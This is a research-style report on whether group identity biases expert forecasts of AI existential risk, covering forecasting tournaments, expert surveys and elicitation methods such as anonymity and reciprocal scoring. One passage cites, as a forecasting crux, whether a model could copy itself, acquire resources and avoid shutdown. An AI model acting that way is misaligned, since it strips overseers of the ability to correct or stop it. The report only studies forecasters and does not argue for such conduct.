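*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* recommends a four-part question for estimating quantities. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best estimate, and then says how likely the true value is to lie between the limits. Considering the limits first should make people less likely to fix on one number and build a narrow range around it.

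The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce agreement. Because the second estimate is anonymous, experts can change their minds or disagree with the group without losing face. But if everyone in the group has the same bias, discussion may give them more arguments for it, so the protocol depends heavily on recruiting people who disagree.

*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports that the protocol named in its title performed well in forecasting geopolitical events against benchmarks that included an equally weighted one. In another trial, 76 people in eight groups estimated 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, and the organisers scored the estimates after the events. The groups' combined estimates almost always beat those of individual members, and estimates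 improved after discussion.

These results are encouraging about accuracy in general, but 14 linked events on one reef are a small sample, and neither study separated charged questions from neutral ones. The results therefore don't show whether discussion reduces identity bias or only corrects misreadings and fills gaps in knowledge.

### Judges and the limits of professional training

Organisers would have less need of these procedures if training protected experts from identity-protective cognition. *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, by Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, reports the experiment mentioned earlier, which tested 253 sitting judges, 800 members of the public, and samples of lawyers and law students. Political sympathies swayed how the public read ambiguous laws, but not how the judges or lawyers read them.

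In one problem, participants had to decide whether a police officer had broken a law on disclosing information by alerting a family-counselling centre. When the centre supported abortion rights, 52 per cent of people with egalitarian and individualist values found a violation, as did 53 per cent of those with hierarchical and communitarian values. Kahan reports that the two groups diverged when the centre opposed abortion, with 60 per cent of the egalitarian individualists finding a violation. The public divided more sharply on the study's other problem.

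Law students were only slightly less biased than the public, which suggests that the judges' resistance came more from professional experience than from an aptitude for law. The study cannot prove this, because people who reason in a partisan way may be less likely to become judges.

The samples were also too small to rule out a modest bias among judges. If the judges were spread evenly across two versions of a problem and four combinations of values, each group would contain about 32 judges, and a comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 25 points. Pooling all the judges reduces that margin, but could still miss a shift as small as the 8 points seen among egalitarian individualists.

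Outside the law, the same judges were as divided along cultural lines as the public over climate change, the legalisation of marijuana and other disputed issues. These were survey answers rather than experimental results, so some of the division may reflect what the judges had read rather than a wish to fit in. Still, nothing in the study suggests that legal training helped them on subjects other than law.

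Many panels ask experts to go beyond their training in this way. An epidemiologist uses professional skills to forecast how fast a virus will spread, but may have no special protection from bias when forecasting whether the public will accept a lockdown. The same applies to an AI researcher forecasting how governments will respond to an accident.

Even within a field, training probably protects people only where the profession agrees on how to reason. Judges and lawyers learn shared rules for interpreting statutes, and other lawyers criticise those who depart from them. Toxicologists did not agree in this way on what animal tests imply for humans. When the Canadian toxicologists classified the evidence from four animal studies of one chemical, only eight of them matched the majority of an official US panel on all four.

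## What AI risk surveys and tournaments show about group differences

Like the toxicologists, people who forecast the dangers of advanced AI have no agreed way of weighing the evidence, and they disagree far more than economists from different parties do. In the best-known comparison, AI experts gave human extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times the probability that skilled general forecasters gave it.

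### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The comparison comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with top accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other threats to humanity. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then joined online groups of their own type. Experts and superforecasters also argued with each other. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says the organisers paid prizes to people whose teammates found their explanations most useful.

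Hadshar summarised the AI results with the institute and gives the median forecasts below. A catastrophe means more than 10 per cent of humans die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| A catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
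| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The 3 per cent figure is the median forecast from only 29 AI experts. Experts from all fields together gave a 6 per cent chance of extinction from any cause, and superforecasters gave 1 per cent. Karger confuses these figures with the ones for AI at one point in the interview.

The tournament's most useful feature for this report's question is its coverage of several causes of extinction. The next table compares superforecasters with the experts on each cause.

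| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Asteroids and other causes outside human control | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

Nuclear experts differed from superforecasters almost as much as AI experts did, so the cause of the gap probably isn't specific to AI. People may enter a field because its dangers worry them, or learn about dangers there that generalists miss. They may also have an identity stake in their subject being important.

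The agreement about asteroids shows that experts don't give higher probabilities to every unlikely disaster. But the asteroid question is a weak neutral comparison, because it was also easier. Both groups could start from estimates of how often asteroids have hit the Earth, and good data limit how much priors or loyalties can affect a forecast.

The outcome also will not settle which group was right about AI. Suppose someone thinks the estimates of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent are equally likely to be correct. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, then by Bayes' rule they should be 50.7 per cent sure of the lower one.

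### Four months of debate

In their private forecasts at the start, AI experts gave a 6 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.5 per cent. By the end, the figures were 3 and 0.38 per cent. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but superforecasters had also lowered their estimate, so the ratio fell only from 12 to 8. In log odds, the gap shrank by 18 per cent.

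Karger puts little weight on even this convergence. It is statistically significant only if the participants' forecasts were independent, and the experts may have been responding to news about AI safety rather than to the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely on long-range questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Participants who saw a high risk from AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but their short-range forecasts were not extreme. They also overestimated how much long-range risk other participants would see.

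Both findings fit motivated reasoning, but they also have innocent explanations. Someone who sincerely expects AI progress to look ordinary for years and then accelerate will make normal short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones. People whose colleagues are all worried about AI may overestimate other people's concern without wanting to. The sceptics' forecasts need the same scrutiny, since a sceptic looking for confirmation could just as easily keep their estimates near zero.

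A survey after the tournament tested whether the groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI would advance. Some participants were asked to assume either that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, or that AI would by then have raised world output by more than 15 per cent in a single year. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or something equally transformative.

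| Assumption | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.225% | 2.20 |
| AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 1.84 |
| Explosive growth by 2070 | 3% | 1% | 1.12 |

The gap between the groups shrank by about a sixth when respondents assumed AGI, and by about half when they assumed explosive growth. This matches another result from the tournament, where AI experts gave a 25 per cent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2 or 3 per cent. Only about 20 AI experts answered the later survey, so the fractions are rough, but much of the disagreement seems to be about what AI will do to the world once it exists.

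### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters beat neither a simple rule that extended the current trend nor one that predicted no change.

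Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test mathematics, general knowledge and reading, respectively.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

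On the olympiad question, the experts' probability was 91 percentage points too low and the superforecasters' was 98 points too low. The two groups shared nearly all of that error, and a shared error is not evidence that loyalty to either group caused it.

The superforecasters were further off than the experts on all four outcomes, which is consistent with a bias toward scepticism. But all four resulted from rapid improvement in language models, so they count as little more than one observation. The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had forecast $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

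In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' where change was fast and less accurate where it was slow. If experts generally expect more change than superforecasters do, that would explain this pattern without any identity stake in AI, although climate experts may also want their own technologies to succeed.

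All the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-run risk were close to zero. Karger compared the third of participants who were most concerned about AI with the third who were least concerned and found that their short-run forecasts were similar. The scoring could therefore reveal little about whether either group had better judgement.

More of the questions will have answers in 2030, and the groups differ on some of them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters gave it 1 per cent.

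### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together people who disagreed even more strongly and asked them to find out why. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 domain experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

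The Forecasting Research Institute's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, gives two groups' median estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. During the project, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8 per cent in log odds. Many participants said that the project's arguments were not what had changed their estimates.

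The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected one of the top cruxes to close about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of participants.

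The sceptics' numbers help explain why the figure is so low. They gave the METR finding about a 1 per cent chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. For those answers to be consistent, their estimate without the finding must be x, where

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × x = 0.1,

so x is about 0.09 per cent. The sceptics would change their minds a great deal if the finding came, but they were 99 per cent sure that they would barely move.

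Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The two groups also agreed more closely on other questions than on their headline forecasts. Sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and concerned participants an 88 per cent chance, that AI would outperform humans at over 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. For a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being, sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance and concerned participants 40 per cent.

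Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that endanger people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to warnings.

The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of disaster over the next thousand years, which they probably would not have done if they had mainly wanted to avoid sounding alarmed about AI. But the public argument is about this century, so a sceptic may risk little by giving a high forecast over a thousand years.

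Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. People who want to agree with their group would be swayed by their peers, but so would people who think their peers are well informed. The institute mentions motivated reasoning as a possible reason why so much discussion produced so little agreement, but the project could not test for it.

### Experts who changed their minds about AI progress

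In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Repeated surveys show whether the groups' forecasts move closer together when the groups see the same events.

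The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the survey of April and May 2026, which repeated a question from the first survey about how important a technology AI will be by 2040. On the question's scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The averages below are for people who answered both times.

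| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts. Their median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. For AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, the medians are 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

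In the 2022 tournament the order was reversed, with experts expecting an advanced AI system in 2046 and superforecasters in 2060. The definitions have changed since then, and the newer panel includes economists and policy researchers, so the two results are not strictly comparable. But within the panel, superforecasters changed their forecasts more than the experts did as AI advanced, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are attached to scepticism about AI progress.

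These questions are about progress and importance, not extinction. Two groups can come to agree on how capable AI will be while still disagreeing about whether it will kill people, as the sceptical and concerned groups did in 2023. In a pilot, METR (2025) and the institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical advances in AI. Such questions are closer to the real disagreement, but the groups were too small to compare reliably.

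### An AI company's staff and the American public

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked its staff and US adults mostly the same questions. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results, reports that the 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults surveyed had similar views of what AI could already do.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of staff and 39 per cent of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers.

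The Nobel figures, like the election polls, are shares of people rather than probabilities, and they probably exaggerate the difference in beliefs. Suppose people say yes when they think the chance is at least 50 per cent, and that beliefs within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points. Shares of 39 and 91 per cent, a gap of 52 points, would then correspond to average beliefs of 46 and 70 per cent, a gap of 24 points.

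Anthropic's staff have an outcome stake, since many of them would gain from rapid progress, and probably an identity stake in working on something important. These stakes could bias their forecasts for 2030 even though they did not overrate AI's present abilities, because anyone can check what AI does today. Staff also have better information, because they build and use the newest systems every day, and people who expect fast progress are more likely to apply for a job at an AI company.

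In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. That staff did not avoid this unwelcome conclusion is slight evidence against the idea that they wanted to flatter the industry. The questions also differed slightly, because adults could answer "don't know" while staff could only skip. According to the Korean summary, 12 to 21 per cent of adults chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis excluded them.

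### What each side could lose by changing its mind

Both camps have reasons to keep their estimates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, writes that online debate has become tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. An AI safety researcher who decided the risk was tiny might lose colleagues, funding and a sense of purpose. A reader replying to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 project went further, arguing that safety researchers, if right, may be among the most important people in history. Superforecasters, the reader argued, would lose little by raising their estimates to 2 or 3 per cent.

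Superforecasters do have something to lose, however. Many are proud of their records, which they built partly by resisting dramatic stories. They are also a small community whose members, Hadshar notes, have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Three of them told Karger that they would not join the 2022 tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

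The concerned group may well have more at stake, but a large stake need not produce a large bias. In the 2023 project, neither group's estimate moved much, but the concerned group's moved further, by 0.29 in log odds compared with 0.18 for the sceptics.

A small identity bias could in principle produce the whole gap between the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's 20 per cent, though the following calculation does not show that it did. Near 50 per cent, Thaler's 9.1-point gap in trust between friendly and unfriendly messages amounts to a bias of about 0.18 in log odds for each message. The two groups differ by 5.3 in log odds. If both sides distorted the evidence equally, each would need to have misjudged about 15 separate pieces of evidence by 0.18. People who have read about AI risk for years have seen far more than 15 arguments.

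Fear of extinction could also bias the estimates. In the electric shock experiments, dread made people slightly underestimate the chance of the outcome they feared. If the same happens here, both groups' estimates could be too low, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

### Rival explanations for the gap

The concerned and sceptical groups of 2023 started from different base rates. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants began with the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, which they took as a precedent for what happens to a less intelligent species. A person could reasonably start from either without any loyalty to a group.

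The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Another reader of the institute's summary suggested asking whether the group trusts such arguments on other subjects. If they do so only for AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they are attached to. The sceptics should also be asked whether they follow a trend as readily when it points to something dramatic. Most participants in the 2022 tournament would have forecast more accurately if they had simply extended recent trends.

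Selection could produce a large gap even if nobody's beliefs were biased. Suppose that, of 1,000 computer scientists, 900 think the risk is 1 per cent and 100 think it is 20 per cent. If 30 per cent of the more worried group and 1 per cent of the others go into AI safety, the field will have 30 people who say 20 per cent and 9 who say 1 per cent. Its median estimate will be 20 per cent, compared with 1 per cent among the remaining computer scientists, without anyone having changed their mind.

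Survey results also depend on who responds. A 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40 and 60 per cent on nearly the same question among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. The wording and date differed slightly, but the main reason for the higher estimate is probably that the audience chose to attend. On other questions, the choice of experts can even reverse the direction of the gap between experts and other groups. Pew Research Center (2025) found AI experts far more positive about AI than the public, whereas the tournament's experts were more worried than the superforecasters.

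Field's survey gives the best evidence that information matters. Among 111 people with experience or training in machine learning, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least concerned people knew the least about such ideas, though safety researchers knew somewhat less about practical machine learning. On a five-point scale, agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI averaged 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry.

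Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. The safety researchers' averages are all exact multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably seven of them. It is also unclear whether reading about AI risk makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Ignorance can't explain the low estimates of the sceptics in 2023, who spent 80 hours on the arguments and still put the risk at 0.12 per cent.

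Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Tournament forecasters estimated the chance of fewer than 5,000 people surviving, the 2023 survey included disempowerment, and many published estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI disaster, come without a defined outcome or deadline. Wording can confuse organisers too. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the expert panel, because it had presented forecasts of what panellists would later say about AI progress as forecasts of the progress itself. But definitions can't explain the gaps in the 2022 tournament or the 2023 project, where both sides answered the same question.

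The effect of a career or financial interest is harder to assess, because it can favor either higher or lower estimates of risk. Safety researchers depend on funders who take the risk seriously. Companies gain if people think AI is powerful, but may lose if people think it is deadly. In Field's survey, industry staff were only 0.3 points more likely than academics to think people overstate the risks, well within the margin of error of about 0.7.

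The table shows what result would favour each explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Base rates | Each group reasons in the same way on subjects where it has no stake |
| Selection | People who join AI safety gave high estimates before joining, and don't raise them afterwards |
| Information | The groups converge after reading the same material from sources both trust |
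| Definitions | The gap shrinks when everyone forecasts the same precisely described event |
| Career or money | Estimates change when people change jobs or sell shares, even if the forecasts are anonymous |
| Identity | Estimates change with who will see them, or with which group an argument seems to favour, when the evidence stays the same |

Surveying the same people for years and comparing their risk estimates before and after a job change could test whether selection or career interest explains the group differences. Some results would still be ambiguous, because someone who raises their estimate after joining a safety organisation may have learned something there or may be adapting to new colleagues.

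Testing whether identity affects forecasts requires an experiment, and no published study appears to have randomly varied anonymity or group identity in forecasts of AI risk. The Harvard poll was anonymous for everybody. Field randomly assigned participants one of four texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave some people articles describing AI systems in human or mechanical terms and others articles about large-scale dangers. These experiments varied what people read, but not who would see their answers or which group the answers seemed to help, so nobody knows how much of the gap in AI risk estimates, if any, comes from identity.

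## Elicitation methods that could reduce identity bias in AI risk estimates

Questions about extinction or an AI takeover by 2100 resolve too late for anyone to pay forecasters for being right. Promising to pay them in 2101 would push their extinction forecasts toward zero, because nobody collects the money if everyone is dead. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is p and reports q, under a rule that costs them q² if humanity survives. They expect to lose (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q is zero, so even a forecaster who believes the chance is 20 per cent would do best by reporting zero.

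Organisers therefore need other ways to encourage accuracy. They can hide forecasters' names, ask about nearer-term events that bear on the long-run risk, pay forecasters for predicting each other's answers, or get opponents to work through their disagreement. Anonymity and payment mainly affect what forecasters report, while evidence from nearer-term events and debate with opponents might also change what they believe.

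### Named and anonymous forecasts

Most of the evidence on anonymity comes from economists, who answer both named and anonymous surveys. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters is anonymous. Marinovic and colleagues quote the economist Dean Croushore, who argues that anonymity makes people feel free to report an extreme forecast they believe in, without pressure to join the consensus.

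Forecasts in the anonymous Philadelphia survey were more spread out than those in the Business Economic Outlook, which names its forecasters. Economists may have been reporting unusual views that they hid when named. Marinovic and colleagues think the economists may instead have been exaggerating more when anonymous.

It is hard to learn much from such comparisons if economists reuse forecasts they have already made, as industry experts say they do. When the European Central Bank asked its own anonymous panel, over 90 per cent in 2008 and over 80 per cent in 2013 said they submitted their latest existing forecast (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023, *Biased Surveys*). AI experts who have given a journalist their p(doom) would probably repeat it too.

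Gemmi and Valchev made a more useful comparison, between economists in the Philadelphia survey and Federal Reserve staff, whose internal forecasts the Fed publishes only after five years. The economists in the survey gave too little weight to information that everyone had, such as the average forecast from the previous survey, as they would if they wanted to stand out from their competitors. The Fed's staff mostly didn't make this error, although their bosses know who they are, so a forecaster may need privacy from the market more than complete anonymity. However, the Fed's forecasts are a single series from one institution, and a small distortion in them could easily go unnoticed.

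Gemmi and Valchev estimate that economists' true disagreement about US growth was 44 per cent as large as the disagreement they reported. If AI forecasters also exaggerate their differences to stand out, some of their disagreement might disappear when they forecast anonymously. But people can stand out with either higher or lower estimates, so this evidence doesn't show that anonymity reduces a lean toward one side.

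Lin, in *Anonymous Forecasts*, did find that anonymity reduced a directional bias. After a switch to anonymous research at the data company Thomson Reuters, anonymous stock analysts' earnings forecasts became less optimistic and more accurate than those of named analysts. The effect was stronger for analysts who were hard to identify from other sources, as one would expect if anonymity caused it. It was also stronger when the analyst's employer had no investment-banking business with the company being forecast. Anonymity may have done less where such business existed because an employer that wants to keep a client benefits from a favorable forecast whether or not the analyst is named.

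Anonymity may also make forecasts less accurate. Croushore acknowledges that some economists think so, because anonymous forecasters can't take credit for good forecasts or blame for bad ones. But putting a reputation at stake doesn't always improve accuracy. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists published more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became established. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) contradicts this result with data from the anonymous Philadelphia survey. Anonymity could explain the difference, but the two surveys differ in other ways too.

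The Philadelphia survey gives each anonymous forecaster a code number so that researchers can follow individual records, which keeps some accountability. An AI panel could do the same and score its members on questions that resolve soon. But AI safety is a small field, so colleagues may still recognise members from their arguments.

### Publishing the balance of a panel

In *Anonymous Accountability*, Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) propose keeping experts' names public but hiding which side each expert leans toward. In their model, every expert files a sealed, named yes-or-no report. An auditor knows which answer each expert's interests or commitments favour. Once all the reports are in, the auditor publishes only how many experts lean each way.

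Knowing how many experts lean toward each answer helps outsiders interpret the panel. If 12 of 20 experts lean toward answering "dangerous" and 15 give that answer, at least three of the 15 must have gone against their leaning. Without the count, outsiders couldn't tell whether the 15 were responding to evidence or the organiser had invited mostly worried people. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that outsiders would learn nothing more about the truth from also knowing each expert's leaning, as long as the reports stayed the same.

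Experts' incentives change if outsiders know each expert's leaning. When an expert from a worried organisation wrongly answers "dangerous", outsiders partly excuse the mistake as predictable, so the expert loses less reputation by siding with the group. Lukyanov and Salakhov compare how much reputation an expert gains by following the evidence against their own leaning, on a large panel where hardly anyone does so. The gain is four times as large under complete secrecy as under full publication, and five times as large when only the count is published.

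The result is theoretical, and extinction estimates fit the model badly. Its main predictions depend on everyone eventually learning the truth, though a weaker version of the incentive remains if they don't. The auditor's count also can't hide leanings that outsiders can guess from an expert's employer or public statements, as they often could with AI researchers. The proposal would work better for a yes-or-no question about the next few years, asked of people who have not taken a public position.

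### Conditional trees

A conditional tree links a long-run question to events that will either happen or not within a few years. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build such trees for AI risk, using questions whose answers would be informative. The long-run question was whether AI would cause human extinction before 2100. According to a Metaculus page also titled *Conditional Trees* (2024), 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalists took part between May 2022 and October 2023.

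Metaculus invites the public to answer the long-run risk question and the four near-term questions that proved most informative about it. For each near-term question, people also estimate the long-run risk twice, once assuming the near-term event happens and once assuming it doesn't.

One way to value a near-term question is to calculate how far its answer should move the forecaster. Let c be the chance of the near-term event and p the present estimate of the long-run risk. Let p₁ be the estimate if the event happens and p₀ the estimate if it doesn't. The expected squared change is

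c(p₁ − p)² + (1 − c)(p₀ − p)².

The answer should improve the forecaster's expected Brier score on the long-run question by the same amount. The next table applies the formula to two invented forecasters.

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the near-term event | 50% | 10% |
| Extinction risk now | 20% | 1% |
| Risk if the event happens | 30% | 5.5% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 10% | 0.5% |
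| Value of the question | 0.01 | 0.000225 |
| Value as a share of p(1 − p) | 6.3% | 2.3% |

For the concerned forecaster, the value is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.01. Their expected Brier score without the answer is p(1 − p), or 0.16, so the answer should reduce it by about 6 per cent. This percentage is a fairer basis for comparing the two people than the squared change, which is always tiny for someone whose estimate is near zero. The question is worth less to the sceptic, who doesn't expect the event to happen.

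Outsiders can also use the near-term question to judge the two forecasters. Suppose an outsider thinks the two are equally likely to have the better view of AI. If the event happens, Bayes' rule gives the concerned forecaster's view a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83 per cent. If it doesn't, the sceptic's view gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64 per cent. If the outsider instead waited until 2100 and humanity had survived, the probability of the sceptic's view would rise only to 55 per cent. This calculation assumes that whoever is right about the near-term event is also right about the long-run risk, but in the 2022 tournament there was almost no link between short-run accuracy and long-run estimates.

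Organisers can also use the conditional estimates to look for motivated reasoning. The concerned forecaster has said in advance that they would raise their estimate by 10 points if the event happened and lower it by 10 if it didn't. If, over many such questions, members of the concerned group move 9 points when the answer is alarming but only 2 when it is reassuring, the difference suggests that they resist unwelcome answers, because ordinary stubbornness would shrink both movements. The same test applies to sceptics in reverse. It requires many questions because other news during the same years also changes people's minds.

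However, nobody can score the conditional estimates themselves. A forecaster who never wants to change their mind can put the risk at 20.5 per cent if the event happens and 19.5 per cent if it doesn't, then update as promised while barely changing their view. A near-term question may also acquire an identity stake of its own once everyone knows that it could embarrass one side.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead when the near-term event is a policy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mask mandate during the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster who thinks masks save lives might still expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. Similarly, someone might give a higher risk of an AI catastrophe if governments pass strict safety laws, since a serious accident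 could be what prompted them. That forecast reflects what the laws' passage would reveal about the danger, rather than whether the forecaster thinks the laws would work.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues' method, reciprocal scoring, replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median.

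Forecasters can coordinate on the truth only if they expect others to aim for it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. But there can be several such points. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. None of them would gain by giving a different answer from the others. However, if they know that one person always does the careful modelling, only the third answer remains stable.

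In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that would resolve within a month, on subjects such as Covid cases, the weather, oil prices and the stock market. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three conditions. In one, the five forecasters with the best Brier scores won $100 each. In another, the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters won the same amount. In the control condition, the researchers drew five winners at random. The table gives median errors, scaled so that the control group's average is zero. Lower numbers are better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raised its average.

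| Condition | People | Error in best guesses | Error in full range | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Reciprocal scoring and Brier scoring produced equally accurate best guesses, and both did better than a control with no reward for accuracy. Participants also gave 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles. When the accuracy measure included these percentiles, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03) but still better than the control.

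This large randomised test shows that people will work to predict what well-informed forecasters think. But the superforecasters they were trying to match were competing for a prize based on real outcomes. On extinction questions, neither group could be rewarded for accuracy in this way.

A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under various policies. Their rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. Assuming no sudden change in policy, their combined median forecast for all of 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but nearly 379,000 people died. Their forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but some 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Separate teams can evidently agree on the effects of policies and still greatly underestimate the danger.

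Participants may also report what they expect others to say. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and 7 said they sometimes hadn't.

#### Why the reference group matters

Karger and colleagues' model can be extended to include a group stake. A forecaster who believes θ and reports f loses α(f − θ)² because they care about the truth, and π(f − m)² for missing the other group's average, m. Add the gain in standing from the shading formula, b × f. The best report is then the one that satisfies

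2α(f − θ) + 2π(f − m) = b.

If both groups hold the same belief and have the same stake, everyone reports the same number. Then f equals m, the second term is zero, and

f = θ + b/(2α).

The result no longer depends on π, the size of the prize the organiser pays for a close match. With α = 1 and b = 0.1, everyone reports 5 points too high. Anyone who reported honestly would lose money, because reports are scored against the group's norm. A panel of safety researchers predicting other safety researchers would have this problem, as would a panel of sceptics predicting other sceptics.

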